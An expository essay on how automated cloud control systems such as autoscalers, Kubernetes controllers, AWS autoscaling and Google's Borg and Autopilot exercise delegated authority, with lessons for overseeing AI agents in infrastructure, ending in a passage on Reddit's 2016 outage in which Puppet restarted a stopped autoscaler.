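# What Failures of Automated Cloud Control Systems Show About Overseeing AI Agents in Infrastructure

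## Control planes and the authority they hold

Cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing capacity over the internet, so a company can use a thousand servers for a single afternoon. Software does most of the work of running these services. It adds and removes servers, chooses which machine runs which program, routes traffic around faults and deletes resources that appear unused, all without waiting for human approval. This usually goes well, and no human staff could do it at the scale of a company like Google. But several large outages between 2016 and 2026 began when such software used a permission that its operators had forgotten about or misjudged. Companies now give similar permissions to AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that choose and carry out actions through software tools. Whether the older failures are a good precedent for these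 agents depends on details, starting with what the older software is and where its authority comes from.

### Control plane and data plane

Engineers divide a large computing system into two parts. The data plane does the work that users ask for, such as answering requests or carrying traffic. The control plane is the software that decides how the system is configured. The terms come from network routers, according to *Control planes and data planes*, a guide from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. A router's data plane moves packets of data according to rules that the control plane writes and sends out. In Amazon's cloud, the control plane launches a rented server, which belongs to the data plane once it is running.

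When a customer clicks to launch a server, the control plane has to find a physical machine with room, connect it to the network, prepare a disk, issue credentials and apply security rules. Data planes are designed to have fewer components, and AWS concludes that they are statistically less likely to fail than control planes. Engineers therefore like a system to "fail static", meaning that it keeps running on the last good configuration when the control plane is unavailable. AWS re:Post's *Reducing control plane dependencies in us-east-1* recommends paying for spare servers in advance as one way to do this, so that nobody has to launch new ones during a failure.

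That protects a service if its control plane stops, but it helps much less if a working control plane makes a wrong change, because the data plane then runs on the wrong configuration.

### How a control loop works

Much of what a control plane does unsupervised happens in control loops. A control loop is a program that repeatedly compares the actual state of a system with a desired state and acts to close the gap. The stock example, which Kubernetes' *Controllers* also uses, is a thermostat: someone sets a temperature, the device measures the room, and it turns the heating on or off. (Kubernetes is widely used open-source software for running programs across a group of machines, called a cluster.) iximiuz Labs' *Kubernetes the (Very) Hard Way* breaks the loop into four steps:

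1. Observe the current state.
2. Compare it with the desired state.
3. Act to close the gap.
4. Repeat.

Suppose the desired state is three running copies of a website and one copy crashes. The loop finds two, starts a third, and goes back to checking. If an engineer deletes a copy on purpose, the loop replaces that one too, as LearnKube's *How does the Kubernetes controller manager work?* points out. The loop has no information about why a copy is missing, so anyone who wants only two copies has to change the desired state.

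A Kubernetes cluster runs many such loops, each responsible for one aspect of the system, and the result one loop reports can trigger another. The designers accept that a cluster may never reach a stable state, which they think does not matter as long as the loops are running and can make useful changes. Labels attached to each object keep the loops from interfering with one another, so a loop that manages one-off jobs does not delete the copies belonging to a website. A loop's scope, the set of things it may change, can therefore depend on just a label.

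### Autoscalers, schedulers, health checks and failover

An autoscaler is a control loop that adds or removes computing capacity according to measured load. The one in Kubernetes changes the number of running copies of a program. It runs every 15 seconds by default, and Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* gives its basic rule as a formula:

$$\text{desired copies} = \left\lceil \text{current copies} \times \frac{\text{measured value}}{\text{target value}} \right\rceil$$

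The half-brackets mean "round up". If ten copies of a web shop are running at 90% load and the target is 60%, ten times 90/60 is 15, so the autoscaler starts five more. If the total work stays the same, each of the 15 copies then runs at 60%, and the autoscaler makes no further changes. It also makes no changes at any load between 54% and 66%, because by default it ignores deviations of up to a tenth of the target.

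Some measurements may be missing. Suppose two of the ten copies report nothing and the other eight report 90%. The bare formula would still call for 15 copies. But Kubernetes counts the copies that didn't report as idle when the figures point towards growth, and as exactly on target when they point towards shrinking. Here the average falls to 72%, and the autoscaler adds two copies instead of five. Before shrinking, the autoscaler also takes the highest of its recommendations from the past five minutes. After that, the default settings let it remove every copy above the configured minimum in a single step. To prevent this, an operator has to think to set a rate limit on actions, which caps how much the software may change in a given time, such as 10% of the copies per minute.

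A scheduler decides which machine runs each job and when to stop or move it. According to *Pod Priority and Preemption*, the scheduler in Kubernetes tries to evict lower-priority jobs when no machine has room for a higher-priority one. One team's overnight report can lose its machine because another team launched a higher-priority job. The documentation warns that a malicious user could give their own jobs the highest priority and push everyone else's out.

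A health check is an automatic test that decides whether a server should keep receiving traffic. AWS's *About the health checks for your Auto Scaling group* describes how the autoscaling service on Amazon's cloud goes further, marking a failing server unhealthy, terminating it and starting another. Depending on a setting, it also detaches or deletes the server's disks. AWS has two safeguards that make sense only if the check itself is sometimes wrong. The autoscaling service normally replaces at most 10% of a group at a time, and it may go slower still if every server looks unhealthy at once, which gives people time to fix the problem before the whole group is gone. Load balancers, which spread incoming requests over a group of servers, disregard the results when every server fails its check and send traffic to all of them, according to AWS's *Health checks for Application Load Balancer target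 groups*.

Cloudsoft's *Consequences of bad health checks in AWS Application Load Balancer* recounts an incident in which an application's health check depended on a response from the database. Under very heavy load, the database slowed down and the checks timed out. The load balancer then stopped sending traffic to the application servers, and the autoscaler replaced them. With no queries arriving, the database recovered, the checks passed, traffic returned, and the cycle repeated. Each outage lasted a few minutes, but the alert that would have woken someone required 15 minutes of downtime, so it never went off.

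Failover means switching work from a component judged faulty to a substitute. AWS groups its data centres into separate zones so that one can fail without the others. When the health of a zone's servers falls below a set threshold, AWS removes that zone's address from the directory browsers use to find where to connect, so visitors go to the remaining zones.

### Where the human decision lies

An engineer can create a Kubernetes autoscaler with one command that names the program, the target load, and the minimum and maximum number of copies. The example in the documentation sets a target processor load of 80% and a range of two to five copies. Whoever chooses these settings must judge that processor load is a fair stand-in for demand, that 80% leaves enough slack, and that five copies will be enough. The autoscaler's control loop then runs every 15 seconds, or about two million times a year,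 and applies those settings without any further human decision.

The judgement may have been correct when it was made, but programs change. A copy of a program often consists of several parts, and according to the Kubernetes documentation, one part can be heavily loaded while the total looks acceptable, in which case the autoscaler does not respond. An operator can avoid this by setting the autoscaler to track a single part by name. But if someone later renames that part, the autoscaler ignores every copy that has no part with the old name. The documentation gives a safe order for the change, which is to add the new name to the autoscaler's configuration before renaming the part. This works only if the engineer making the change knows the autoscaler is there, and that engineer may have been hired years after it was set up.

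### Unnoticed delegation

Four questions show whether people still have a grip on authority they have handed to software:

- What may the software do?
- On what signal does it act?
- By whose grant does it hold this authority, and until when?
- How is it stopped?

Unnoticed delegation is authority that software holds and uses while the people responsible for it cannot answer these four questions, even though the answers may be in a manual. Amazon's autoscaling service is a useful test because AWS has published all four answers, and they are still hard to remember.

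AWS's *AutoScalingServiceRolePolicy* allows the autoscaling service to start, stop and terminate servers, remove them from load balancers, and delete alarms. The server permissions cover all resources, without conditions. Any restriction to the servers in the autoscaler's own groups therefore comes from how Amazon wrote the service, not from the policy.

Rising load is only one of the signals that trigger automatic scaling. AWS's *Suspend and resume Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling processes* also lists failed health checks, schedules, a server reaching its maximum permitted age, and an uneven spread of servers between zones. A zone's recovery from an outage can be enough to trigger rebalancing.

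The autoscaling service acts through a "role", a bundle of permissions. AWS's *Service-linked roles for Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling* explains that AWS normally creates this role automatically when a customer sets up a first autoscaling group. The customer cannot edit the role's permissions and cannot delete it while any group still uses it. The role has no stated end date, and this arrangement makes the grant very easy to forget. Amazon wrote the underlying policy in January 2018 and had reached version 8 by February 2024, so a customer who set up a group in 2018 may be granting permissions that nobody at the company has ever read. The design is still safe in several respects. Only the autoscaling service can use the role, the lock on deletion keeps customers from breaking their own systems by accident, and AWS advises customers to delete roles they no longer use.

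To stop the service, an operator must choose which of nine processes to suspend, since each is suspended separately. If only the launching of servers is suspended, the service keeps terminating unhealthy servers without replacing them, according to AWS's *How suspended processes affect other processes*. If an operator marks a server healthy by hand, the health check process may override the mark. Other tools can also prompt people to undo a suspension. Spectral's *Ensure Auto Scaling group does not have suspended processes*, a rule in a security vendor's catalogue, treats a suspended process as a low-risk fault and gives instructions for resuming it. The rule allows for suspension during an investigation, but a colleague clearing a list of warnings may not know that an investigation is under way.

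AWS logs every action the service takes. The company's help site, AWS re:Post, explains how to search the log to find which user or service terminated a server. This is valuable, but customers can do it only after the server is gone.

By this standard, nearly all automation is unnoticed by somebody, and people automate so that they don't have to think about it. No engineer can remember the answers for every loop in a cluster, but the responsible people need to be able to find them in time to act. An on-call engineer who can look up all four in a couple of minutes is reasonably well prepared, but one who does not know there is anything to look up is in trouble. Outsiders often cannot tell which situation an engineer was in, because a postmortem, the written account of an incident and its causes, seldom records what operators knew beforehand.

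### Why people lose track

This difficulty predates the cloud. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, examined process plants and aircraft cockpits, where designers had automated the routine work and left a human operator to watch and take over when something went wrong. She argued that this arrangement undermines itself, because designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that includes the hardest ones.

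Meanwhile, the operator loses the practice that those tasks require. Manual skill fades without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people best remember what they use often. An operator who has to step in suddenly also lacks a picture of the current situation. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually run plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. An emergency leaves no time for this, and it is likely to call for unusual actions, which take more skill than normal ones.

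People are also poor at monitoring. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Bainbridge also calls the monitor's job "an impossible task" in principle. If the computer is there because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, no person can check its decisions as it makes them. A person can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

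Bainbridge's observation that automatic control can camouflage a failure by compensating for it, until it no longer can, fits autoscalers particularly well. Imagine that a faulty release makes each request to the web shop need more and more processing. The autoscaler goes from 10 copies to 15, then to 20, which keeps the load per copy near 60%, so customers notice nothing. Then the count reaches the maximum that someone set years ago, and the staff discover the fault only when it is already severe.

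Bainbridge's five-page paper argues from other people's studies of plants and pilots, and not all of it applies to cloud operations. Reliability engineers have recognised themselves in it: Reed (2020), in *When /bin/sh Strikes Back*, showed its opening pages at one of their conferences under the title "A Longstanding Question". But Bainbridge's operators might see nothing happen for weeks, while reliability engineers make repairs all the time. SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA*, the report of a 2017 workshop with engineers from Etsy, IBM and the stock exchange IEX, estimates that without continuous repair work most internet platforms would stop within weeks, and all of them within a year. Engineers who make repairs that often keep their general skills, but they practise on common faults and get no practice with a control loop that has worked for three years.

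The same workshop report opens with a maxim it calls Woods' Theorem, after David Woods, who studies how people work with complex systems. The maxim is that as a system grows more complex, the accuracy of any single agent's model of it falls rapidly. Despite the name, nobody has proved it. The reasoning is that nobody sees the software directly. Engineers infer what it is doing from their screens and act on that inference, while colleagues keep changing the software.

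In one of the workshop's three cases, a team wanted to build a single test server and edited the recipe that an automatic configuration tool used to set it up. An update process that checked for new recipes every ten minutes found this one and began installing the new web server software on several hundred machines, where the software failed to start. The team had believed that setting up one server could not affect the rest. The site stayed up on a handful of machines whose update process happened to be broken. In terms of the four questions, the team knew that the tool could install software but not that editing a recipe would make it do so everywhere.

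The companies chose the three cases themselves, and staff contained the trouble in all of them, so the cases can't show how common such surprises are. They are better evidence of how the surprises arise. In each case, the weakness had existed for weeks or months before something minor triggered it, and experts often reacted to surprises in their own systems by saying, "I didn't know that it worked this way."

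### Automation bias is a different problem

Writers on human oversight of AI usually worry about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that it can cause otherwise knowledgeable people to make crucial and even obvious errors. Their case studies are Tesla's Autopilot, incidents involving Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and air defence in the US Army and Navy.

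Automation bias can occur only when someone sees the software's output. An engineer who gets the recommendation "remove five servers" and approves it without checking may be showing automation bias. If the software removes the servers and the engineer never learns that a decision took place, that is unnoticed delegation. Kahn and colleagues recommend training, better design and better processes against bias, but training people to be sceptical does little for an engineer who never sees the decision. That engineer needs a list of what the software is allowed to do, or an alert when it does it.

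The first problem can turn into the second. Bainbridge observed that operators do not monitor automatic equipment effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. An engineer might read the autoscaler's daily report closely for a month, skim it for a year and then filter it into a folder, and the engineer's successor might never learn that the report exists.

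## Google's clusters: automated decisions that mostly go well

Companies write postmortems about outages, so a set of cases taken only from postmortems makes automation look worse than it is. Google's engineers have published measurements of what happened when software took over routine decisions in the company's internal clusters, and these help correct that bias.

Google's scheduler, Borg, manages the clusters. A typical cluster has about 10,000 machines, each running dozens of programs. Engineers give Borg a job, such as an authentication service. Each job consists of one or more tasks, which are usually identical copies of one program. Borg finds machines with room for the tasks and, like the Kubernetes scheduler, can evict lower-priority tasks.

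To judge whether a task fits, Borg needs a limit on how much memory and processor time the task may use. Traditionally the job's owners, the engineers responsible for it, set this limit. If they set it too low, Borg may kill the task for running out of memory, or slow it down when other tasks need the processor. If they set it too high, capacity sits idle. Google charges its teams for what they reserve, but *Autopilot* (Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues, 2020) found that this did little to stop owners from reserving too much. Owners still ask for more than they need because a crash is far worse for them than an oversized reservation.

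### How Autopilot sets a limit

Autopilot is the main autoscaler for Google's internal work. It has three control loops for each job. One changes the number of tasks, as the Kubernetes autoscaler does, and the other two change each task's memory and processor limits. It does not apply what it learns from one job to another.

The simpler of its two methods for setting limits is the moving window, which computes a statistic from the job's past usage. For most statistics, older readings count for less, according to a half-life:

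$$\text{weight} = 2^{-\text{age}/\text{half-life}}$$

The half-life is 48 hours for memory, so a reading from two days ago counts half as much as a current one, and 12 hours for processor time. The statistic depends on how well the job tolerates slowdowns or memory failures. For a batch job, which does background work without a strict deadline, Autopilot bases the processor limit on average use, because occasional slowdowns do little harm. For a job that can hardly tolerate a memory failure, it bases the memory limit on the highest recent peak. Autopilot then adds a safety margin of 10–15% (less for large limits) and uses the highest recommendation from the past hour. If the peak was 6 GB, the limit is a little under 7 GB.

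The second method, which Google calls machine learning, chooses the half-life and the margin separately for each job. It runs many small models side by side, each with its own values for these two settings. Each model tries every possible limit $L$ and picks the one with the lowest cost:

$$\text{cost}(L) = w_o \cdot \text{over}(L) + w_u \cdot \text{under}(L) + w_\Delta \cdot \text{change}(L)$$

Here $\text{over}(L)$ counts the usage readings above the limit, $\text{under}(L)$ counts those below it, and $\text{change}(L)$ is 1 if the limit would differ from the model's previous one and 0 otherwise. The last term penalizes changes because a task with a new limit may no longer fit on its machine, and Borg then has to move a task. Autopilot regularly calculates how each model's limits would have performed on the job's past usage and uses the model with the lowest cost, including a penalty for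 switching models. It can do this because, once the usage is known, it can nearly always calculate the cost of the limits it did not choose.

Engineers tune the weights in simulations to roughly reflect the cost of a failure against the cost of idle hardware. They also inspect the jobs that fared worst by hand and, if the results are unacceptable, give those jobs more influence in the next round. Rzadca and colleagues chose many simple models partly because owners had to be able to understand the limits. If a model is slow to lower its limit, for instance, the job's usage probably jumps around.

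Autopilot is also slow to remove capacity. The Kubernetes autoscaler looks back five minutes by default before removing copies. Among the Google jobs whose task count Autopilot adjusts, about 40% wait two days and another 35% wait three. Owners can also set a rate limit on the removal of surplus tasks, usually at a pace that would halve the number in an hour.

### The comparison with manual limits

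Rzadca and colleagues compared 20,000 jobs over a month, 5,000 from each of four groups. People set the memory limits for two of the groups, one with hard limits and one with soft limits. Autopilot set the limits for the other two, using a different method for each. Borg kills a task as soon as it exceeds a hard limit, but lets a task exceed a soft limit while the machine has spare memory.

| How the limit was set | Average share of reserved memory left unused | Out-of-memory failures per task per day | Days on which a job had serious failures |
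|---|---|---|---|
| By people, hard limit | 60% | 0.069 | 807 |
| By people, soft limit | 46% | 0.019 | 994 |
| Autopilot, moving window | 31% | 0.002 | 131 |
| Autopilot, machine learning | 23% | 0.013 | 98 |

A day counts as serious if the job lost at least five tasks, or a seventh of its tasks if that was more. The paper's headline figures for waste, 23% and 46%, are Autopilot's better result and the result for the better of the two manual groups. The paper's claim of a tenfold reduction in severely affected jobs matches the 98 and 994 in the last column. The reduction is about eightfold when compared with hard limits.

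Machine learning saves more memory than the moving window but causes more failures per task. Rzadca and colleagues consider this intended, because the method allows an occasional failure where the remaining tasks can absorb the work. Jobs that had failures were also less likely to have them on more than one day. Among jobs with any failure during the month, 46% had failures on only one day with machine learning, compared with 28% with the moving window.

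This was an observational study, so the groups may have differed in ways unrelated to Autopilot. Some owners may have kept manual limits because Autopilot handled their jobs badly, and the authors suspect people choose soft limits for jobs with erratic memory use. A large randomised experiment was impractical because moving big production jobs to Autopilot required their owners' consent.

To partly address this, the researchers followed 500 jobs that switched to Autopilot in a single month. Average unused memory fell from 75% in the month before to 20% in the month after, which cut the waste from the equivalent of 1,870 machines' memory to 162. The number of days on which a job had any memory failure fell from 348 to 48. But nearly all these jobs had hard limits before the switch, and Autopilot uses soft ones, so some of the drop in failures may come from gentler enforcement. Soft limits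 cannot easily explain the whole drop in waste, since people using them in the larger sample still left 46% of memory unused.

In *Borg: the Next Generation* (2020), Tirmazi, Barker and colleagues found the same pattern for processor time in records from eight clusters. Full autoscaling cut the unused reservation by more than 25% for the vast majority of jobs. Two of the researchers also worked on the Autopilot paper, so this is not independent confirmation, but Google released the records for outsiders to analyse.

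### How the delegation spread

Google introduced each new Autopilot method for setting limits in stages. The method first ran in simulations on saved records, then in a dry run alongside the production system, which logged its recommendations without applying them. At both stages engineers paid particular attention to the jobs with the worst results, which exposed bugs and unintended effects. If the results held up, the method set real limits for a small fraction of users in one cluster, where even a complete failure was unlikely to be catastrophic because other clusters could take over the traffic. After that trial, Google extended the method to the whole fleet one cluster at a time, with gaps of several hours and the option of rolling back.

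Google's standard monitoring dashboard showed the limits that Autopilot would have set, even for jobs that did not use it. Job owners could therefore see how Autopilot would respond to a Monday-morning peak or a new release before letting it control their jobs' limits.

After these trials, Google enrolled all new jobs by default, along with existing jobs that had a combined limit of up to about ten machines. It notified owners well in advance and let them opt out. By 2020, jobs on Autopilot accounted for over 48% of resource usage across the fleet and 88% of processor use among batch jobs.

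Rzadca and colleagues report "practically no user backlash" to the automatic enrolment. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of consent, since people who have not noticed a change don't complain about it. The paper does not report how many owners opted out or how many read the notice.

### What owners still saw and decided

Owners no longer chose each limit, but they could set upper and lower bounds, choose the method, state how well their job tolerated failures, and reserve extra capacity for failover traffic. To have Autopilot change the number of tasks, they had to choose at least a target load. They could also supply their own formula and have Autopilot apply the result. For example, the load on Google's file servers depends mostly on the total size of the files they manage, so that size is a better guide than past processor use. Three months after Google introduced this option,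 Autopilot was using such formulas to manage 13% of the fleet's resources, which suggests that many owners wanted to decide how their jobs were scaled without doing the scaling themselves.

Three of the four questions about delegated authority therefore had answers that were easy to find. Autopilot could change limits and task counts, it normally acted on past usage, and an owner could turn it off with a setting. It was harder to tell how the owner had authorized it. If a job was enrolled by default, its owner had authorized Autopilot only by not objecting, and an engineer who inherited the job a year later had never received the notice. That engineer would probably still find out about Autopilot, because its limits appeared on the dashboard people already used to manage the job.

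Knowing that Autopilot was running did not always help people diagnose a fault. One team's job began running out of memory after moving to Autopilot, and the team blamed the way Autopilot set limits. A few weeks later they found the real cause, a rare bug in their own program that wrote to the wrong part of memory. They had not noticed the bug before because the manual limit was looser.

Autopilot can hide faults too. Rzadca and colleagues describe a job with manual limits whose new release leaked memory, meaning that it kept claiming memory without releasing it. At about 17:30 tasks started to fail and the monitoring system alerted the engineer on call, who did not manage to raise the limit until 19:30. They argue that Autopilot would probably have prevented the failures by raising the limit automatically, giving staff more time to find the leak. That would have been better for users, but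 the failures triggered the alert, so without them staff would have needed some other prompt to look for the leak. Bainbridge described this problem of automatic control camouflaging a fault. The remedy is an alert when a limit keeps rising.

### A scheduling rule written by AI

The 48% figure is from 2020, and Google's more recent papers on Borg deal mainly with other decisions. Outside Google, the moving window directly inspired a Kubernetes tool that adjusts memory and processor limits. Google now uses AI to help choose the machine for each job.

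Placement matters because a machine can run out of memory while half its processor time is still free. Engineers call the leftover capacity stranded. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI system of the same name from Google DeepMind found a placement rule that leaves less capacity stranded. Engineers gave the system the rule Borg already used and a simulator that scored rules by replaying past workloads. Language models proposed changes to the rule's code, the system ran and scored each new version, and the better versions fed into later rounds.

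The resulting rule is a function of a few lines. Let $c$ be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would take, and $m$ the share of its free memory. Then

$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

and Borg prefers the machine with the highest score. The two fractions add up to least when $c$ and $m$ are equal, so the rule favours machines where the job would use up both resources in proportion. The first two terms favour machines with plenty of room.

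For a job that needs 2 processor cores and 8 GB of memory, a machine with 4 cores and 16 GB free scores −3. A machine with 4 cores and 80 GB free scores −5.8, because the job would take half its free cores but only a tenth of its free memory, leaving 72 GB with only two cores to use it. A machine with 20 cores and 80 GB free gets the job because it has the highest score of the three, −2.2.

Novikov and colleagues checked the rule on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve had not seen, and Google then deployed it across the fleet. Measurements after deployment agreed with the simulator and showed that the rule recovers otherwise stranded computing resources equal to an average of 0.7% of Google's total. According to Google DeepMind's accompanying announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the rule had been in use for over a year by May 2025.

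The rule only helps to rank machines that Borg has already identified as available and able to run the job. A bad rule could waste a lot of capacity, but it could not send a job to a machine that couldn't run it.

Google chose this approach over deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network to make placements by trial and error. Novikov and colleagues cite the code's interpretability, predictability, and ease of debugging and deployment, which they call "essential qualities for a mission-critical system". They also report that the code performed better, so the choice does not show how much efficiency Google would have given up for readability.

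An engineer can check the formula by hand and still be unable to say why Borg placed a particular job on a particular machine, because Borg weighs the formula's score along with other objectives. Tirmazi and colleagues listed explaining a scheduler's decisions as an open research question.

### Fixed rules and live decisions

AlphaEvolve's work on this rule ended before deployment. No language model runs when Borg places a job, and the rule stays the same until someone releases a new version. Engineers can therefore review the AI's entire contribution in advance.

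Another Google system uses a learned model while it runs. *LAVA* (Ling, Worah and colleagues, 2024) describes how Borg predicts the lifetime of virtual machines, the simulated computers that cloud customers rent. Several virtual machines share one physical machine, and a single long-lived one can keep it from becoming empty. Google needs empty machines for maintenance and for virtual machines that take up most or all of a physical one. Predicting a lifetime only once, at the start, is not good enough, because if just 1% of the virtual machines predicted to be short-lived are actually long-lived, a physical machine that receives 70 of them is more likely than not to have at least one that stays.

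Borg therefore repeats the prediction as time passes. In one example, a new virtual machine has an expected life of 0.2 days, but if it is still running after a day, the model predicts that it will last four more. In production, the approach increased the share of empty machines by 2.3 to 9.2 percentage points. The model is built from decision trees and is not a language model. Google retrains it periodically and tests each version together with the Borg release that contains it.

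Engineers can test such a model on old data, but they cannot work out its behaviour on paper as they can with AlphaEvolve's formula, so they have to rely more on limiting what its predictions can affect and on measuring results. Autopilot's machine learning is somewhere in between, because each model is simple but the choice among them changes while jobs run. An AI agent with infrastructure permissions also makes its decisions live, and it can usually choose among many more kinds of action than a model that predicts one number.

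Writing fixed rules is becoming routine work for AI. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year after the system was announced, calls it a core component of Google's infrastructure. Since the announcement, the system has improved rules for deciding what to keep in fast temporary storage and for reorganising data in Spanner, Google's database. Engineers can easily review one short formula, but reviewing all such rules will take more effort as their number grows.

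Testing could change in a similar way. Google has a detailed replica of Borg that replays the saved state of real clusters, but a single result takes between 1 and 18 hours. In *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression*, Akhauri, Lewandowski and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to predict the replica's efficiency results almost immediately. The rank correlation between its predictions and the replica's results averaged 0.9 and reached 0.99 in the best case. Google already uses an automatic tool to tune Borg's settings. If that tool came to rely on predicted results, engineers would still need to run the slow replica on a sample of cases to find out when the predictions were wrong.

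### The case for delegation

Autopilot had favourable conditions. Most of its decisions are small and soon corrected, and Google's jobs are built to survive the loss of a task. Google's maintenance software, which caused a major outage in June 2019, could do much more damage at once. But the case for letting software make decisions is very strong where mistakes do little harm and are easy to measure.

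Borg places tasks automatically largely because there are too many placements for human staff to make. Tirmazi and colleagues report that an average Borg cluster received 3,360 new jobs an hour in 2019, or nearly one every second. Each job could contain many tasks, and Borg also had to find new places for tasks that were already running.

People can set memory limits by hand, but they rarely update them. In a sample of 10,000 manually managed jobs, owners made only 334 changes in a month. At half an hour per change, that is about a month of full-time work for one person. Autopilot adjusts limits a few hundred times as often, so matching it by hand would take a few hundred full-time people for those 10,000 jobs alone.

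Owners who set memory limits manually padded them to avoid crashes, but their jobs still ran out of memory more often than jobs whose limits Autopilot set. After one service switched to Autopilot, its memory failures fell from about 2,000 a day to a negligible number.

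## Reddit, August 2016: an autoscaler that was switched back on

A job owner at Google can turn Autopilot off with a setting. Engineers at the discussion site Reddit also turned off their autoscaler before maintenance on 11 August 2016, but another program started it again while they were working. The autoscaler then terminated hundreds of healthy servers. Reddit was down for about 90 minutes and slow for about another 90, according to O'Reilly's *Force Multiplier*, an extract from a handbook on running software.

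### The plan and the interruption

Reddit rented its servers from Amazon. Traffic at night was about half the daytime level, so the company had built an autoscaler that added servers in busy hours and removed them in quiet ones to save money. It tracked how busy the servers were and adjusted the number it requested from Amazon's autoscaling service. Neil Williams, who led Reddit's infrastructure team, described the system in a 2017 conference talk, *The Evolution of Reddit.com's Architecture*.

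The autoscaler also used ZooKeeper to check which servers were alive. Apache's *ZooKeeper* describes the software as a coordination service. It is a small shared store, copied across several machines, for information that many programs have to agree on. At Reddit, a small program on each server registered that server in ZooKeeper. The autoscaler treated any server missing from the register as failed and replaced it. This applied even to the cache servers, which keep copies of frequently used data. Reddit never scaled their number up or down, but used the autoscaler to replace any that died.

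In mid-2016 Reddit was finishing a move to a newer, private network inside Amazon's cloud, and the ZooKeeper machines were the last to go. The slides for the talk, Williams's *Reddit's Architecture* (2017), list the plan:

1. Start a new ZooKeeper cluster on the new network.
2. Stop the autoscaler.
3. Switch the reporting program on every server from the old cluster to the new one.
4. Switch the autoscaler to the new cluster.
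5. Restart the autoscaler.

Step 2 shows that the engineers had foreseen the danger. Each server they switched in step 3 would disappear from the old register, and a running autoscaler would treat it as dead. Doing step 4 first would not have helped, because the new register started out empty.

The engineers were on step 3 and had switched about a third of the servers when Puppet, a program that manages the setup of machines, restarted the autoscaler. The autoscaler was still reading the old register, so it terminated the servers they had already switched. This took 16 seconds, according to Reddit's postmortem, as quoted in a later summary, *Why Reddit was down on Aug 11*.

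Published accounts disagree on some details. The Register (2016) reported that the engineers had turned off ZooKeeper and that other software had switched it back on, but Williams's slides and the postmortem summary both show that this happened to the autoscaler. O'Reilly's *Governor* says the autoscaler shut down nearly every machine. Williams's figure of a third is more credible, since he was there and only the switched servers were missing from the old register. The postmortem summary dates the outage to 2017, a year after The Register reported it. While the site was down, its status account mentioned only "a slight issue with a routine software upgrade", as quoted in TNW's *Reddit is down so expect a population boom in about 9 months* (2016).

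### Why Puppet restarted the autoscaler

Puppet is a configuration management tool. Engineers describe in one central place how each machine should be set up, including which services should run, and Puppet makes the machines match. As Laura Nolan (2019) points out in *Managing Systems in an Age of Dynamic Complexity*, companies use such tools because machines that people update by hand gradually drift apart, causing faults that are hard to diagnose. Nolan is a reliability engineer who has written about the Reddit outage several times.

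Puppet is itself a control loop. By default, it checks each machine against the description every 30 minutes, according to its documentation. Williams mentions that it ran every half hour at Reddit.

Reddit's central description evidently still required the autoscaler to be running. The engineers had stopped it on its own machine, so Puppet started it again at its next run, as it would have after a crash. Puppet can reverse a change without information about who made it or why, as can the Kubernetes loop that replaces a deleted copy. The summary of the postmortem, however, says the software reversed the change because it detected that someone had made it manually.

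Both programs did what engineers had built them to do. Puppet restored a stopped service, and the autoscaler replaced servers that were missing from its register. The engineers' mistake was recording the autoscaler's shutdown on the machine itself rather than in the central description that Puppet enforced.

Stopping a program or withdrawing its authority is a change to the system like any other, so any control loop responsible for that program can undo it. This matters to a company that disables automation in an emergency, as Amazon did in October 2025, and to anyone designing an off switch for an AI agent. For example, if a Kubernetes cluster is set to keep one copy of an agent running and someone kills the agent's process, Kubernetes starts another.

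At Reddit, a manual stop of the autoscaler could last at most 30 minutes, until Puppet's next run. If a ten-minute job starts at a random time between runs, it has a two-in-three chance of finishing before the next one, while a job of half an hour or more has no chance. An engineer could stop the autoscaler by hand for several short jobs and reasonably conclude that the method was safe. There is no record of whether anyone at Reddit had done so.

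The engineers probably knew how Puppet worked. Williams recalls that it took them a moment to realise what had happened, "and then we all face palmed rather heavily", which is how people react when they have overlooked something they already knew. The engineers in the SNAFUcatchers workshop, by contrast, often had not known that their systems could behave as they did. In terms of the four questions about delegated authority, Reddit's team knew what the autoscaler could do and how to stop it, but overlooked Puppet's permission to start it.

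There were better ways to turn the autoscaler off. The engineers could have changed the central description to say that it should be stopped, and Puppet would then have enforced their decision. They could also have paused Puppet on that machine. Puppet's *Man Page* (2026) describes a command that does this by creating a lock file, and recommends it for people who don't want the central configuration to override a local change. But Puppet then stops making any other corrections on that machine until someone remembers to remove the lock.

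Williams also suggests putting an exit command at the top of the autoscaler's script, so that it would have quit as soon as Puppet started it. This would have worked unless the central description also covered the script's contents, in which case Puppet could have removed the command.

Engineers at Elastic, a search software company, anticipated this kind of conflict when they wanted to make many internal code repositories private. They first checked which ones their management tool, Terrazzo, controlled, because it would have immediately reversed the change.

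Software should sometimes undo what a person has done, because a stopped service is usually the result of a fault or an oversight, and restarting it is useful.

### Sixteen seconds

According to Williams's slides, the autoscaler terminated hundreds of servers, which works out to at least a dozen a second. Google's *Being On-Call* gives five minutes as a typical response time for engineers on call for a service with users waiting, almost 19 times as long as the autoscaler took. Reddit's engineers didn't have to be called, because they were already working on the migration. They worked out the cause very quickly, but the autoscaler had already terminated the servers.

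More attentive staff could not have prevented this, but a rate limit could have reduced the damage. If the autoscaler had been able to terminate only 1% of the servers per minute, Reddit would have lost 5% of them after five minutes, and losing a third would have taken more than half an hour. The autoscaler would still have misidentified which servers were dead, but the engineers would have had time to stop it again. However, the limit would also slow the replacement of servers after a real mass failure.

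### Why the site stayed slow

The application servers, which run the site's code, were fairly easy to replace. They hold no important data, so a new one works as well as an old one once it has started. The cache servers were harder to replace. When someone opens a page, Reddit's software checks the cache for the posts and comments and queries the database only for what is missing. A new cache server is empty, or "cold", so at first every request sent to it leads to a database query.

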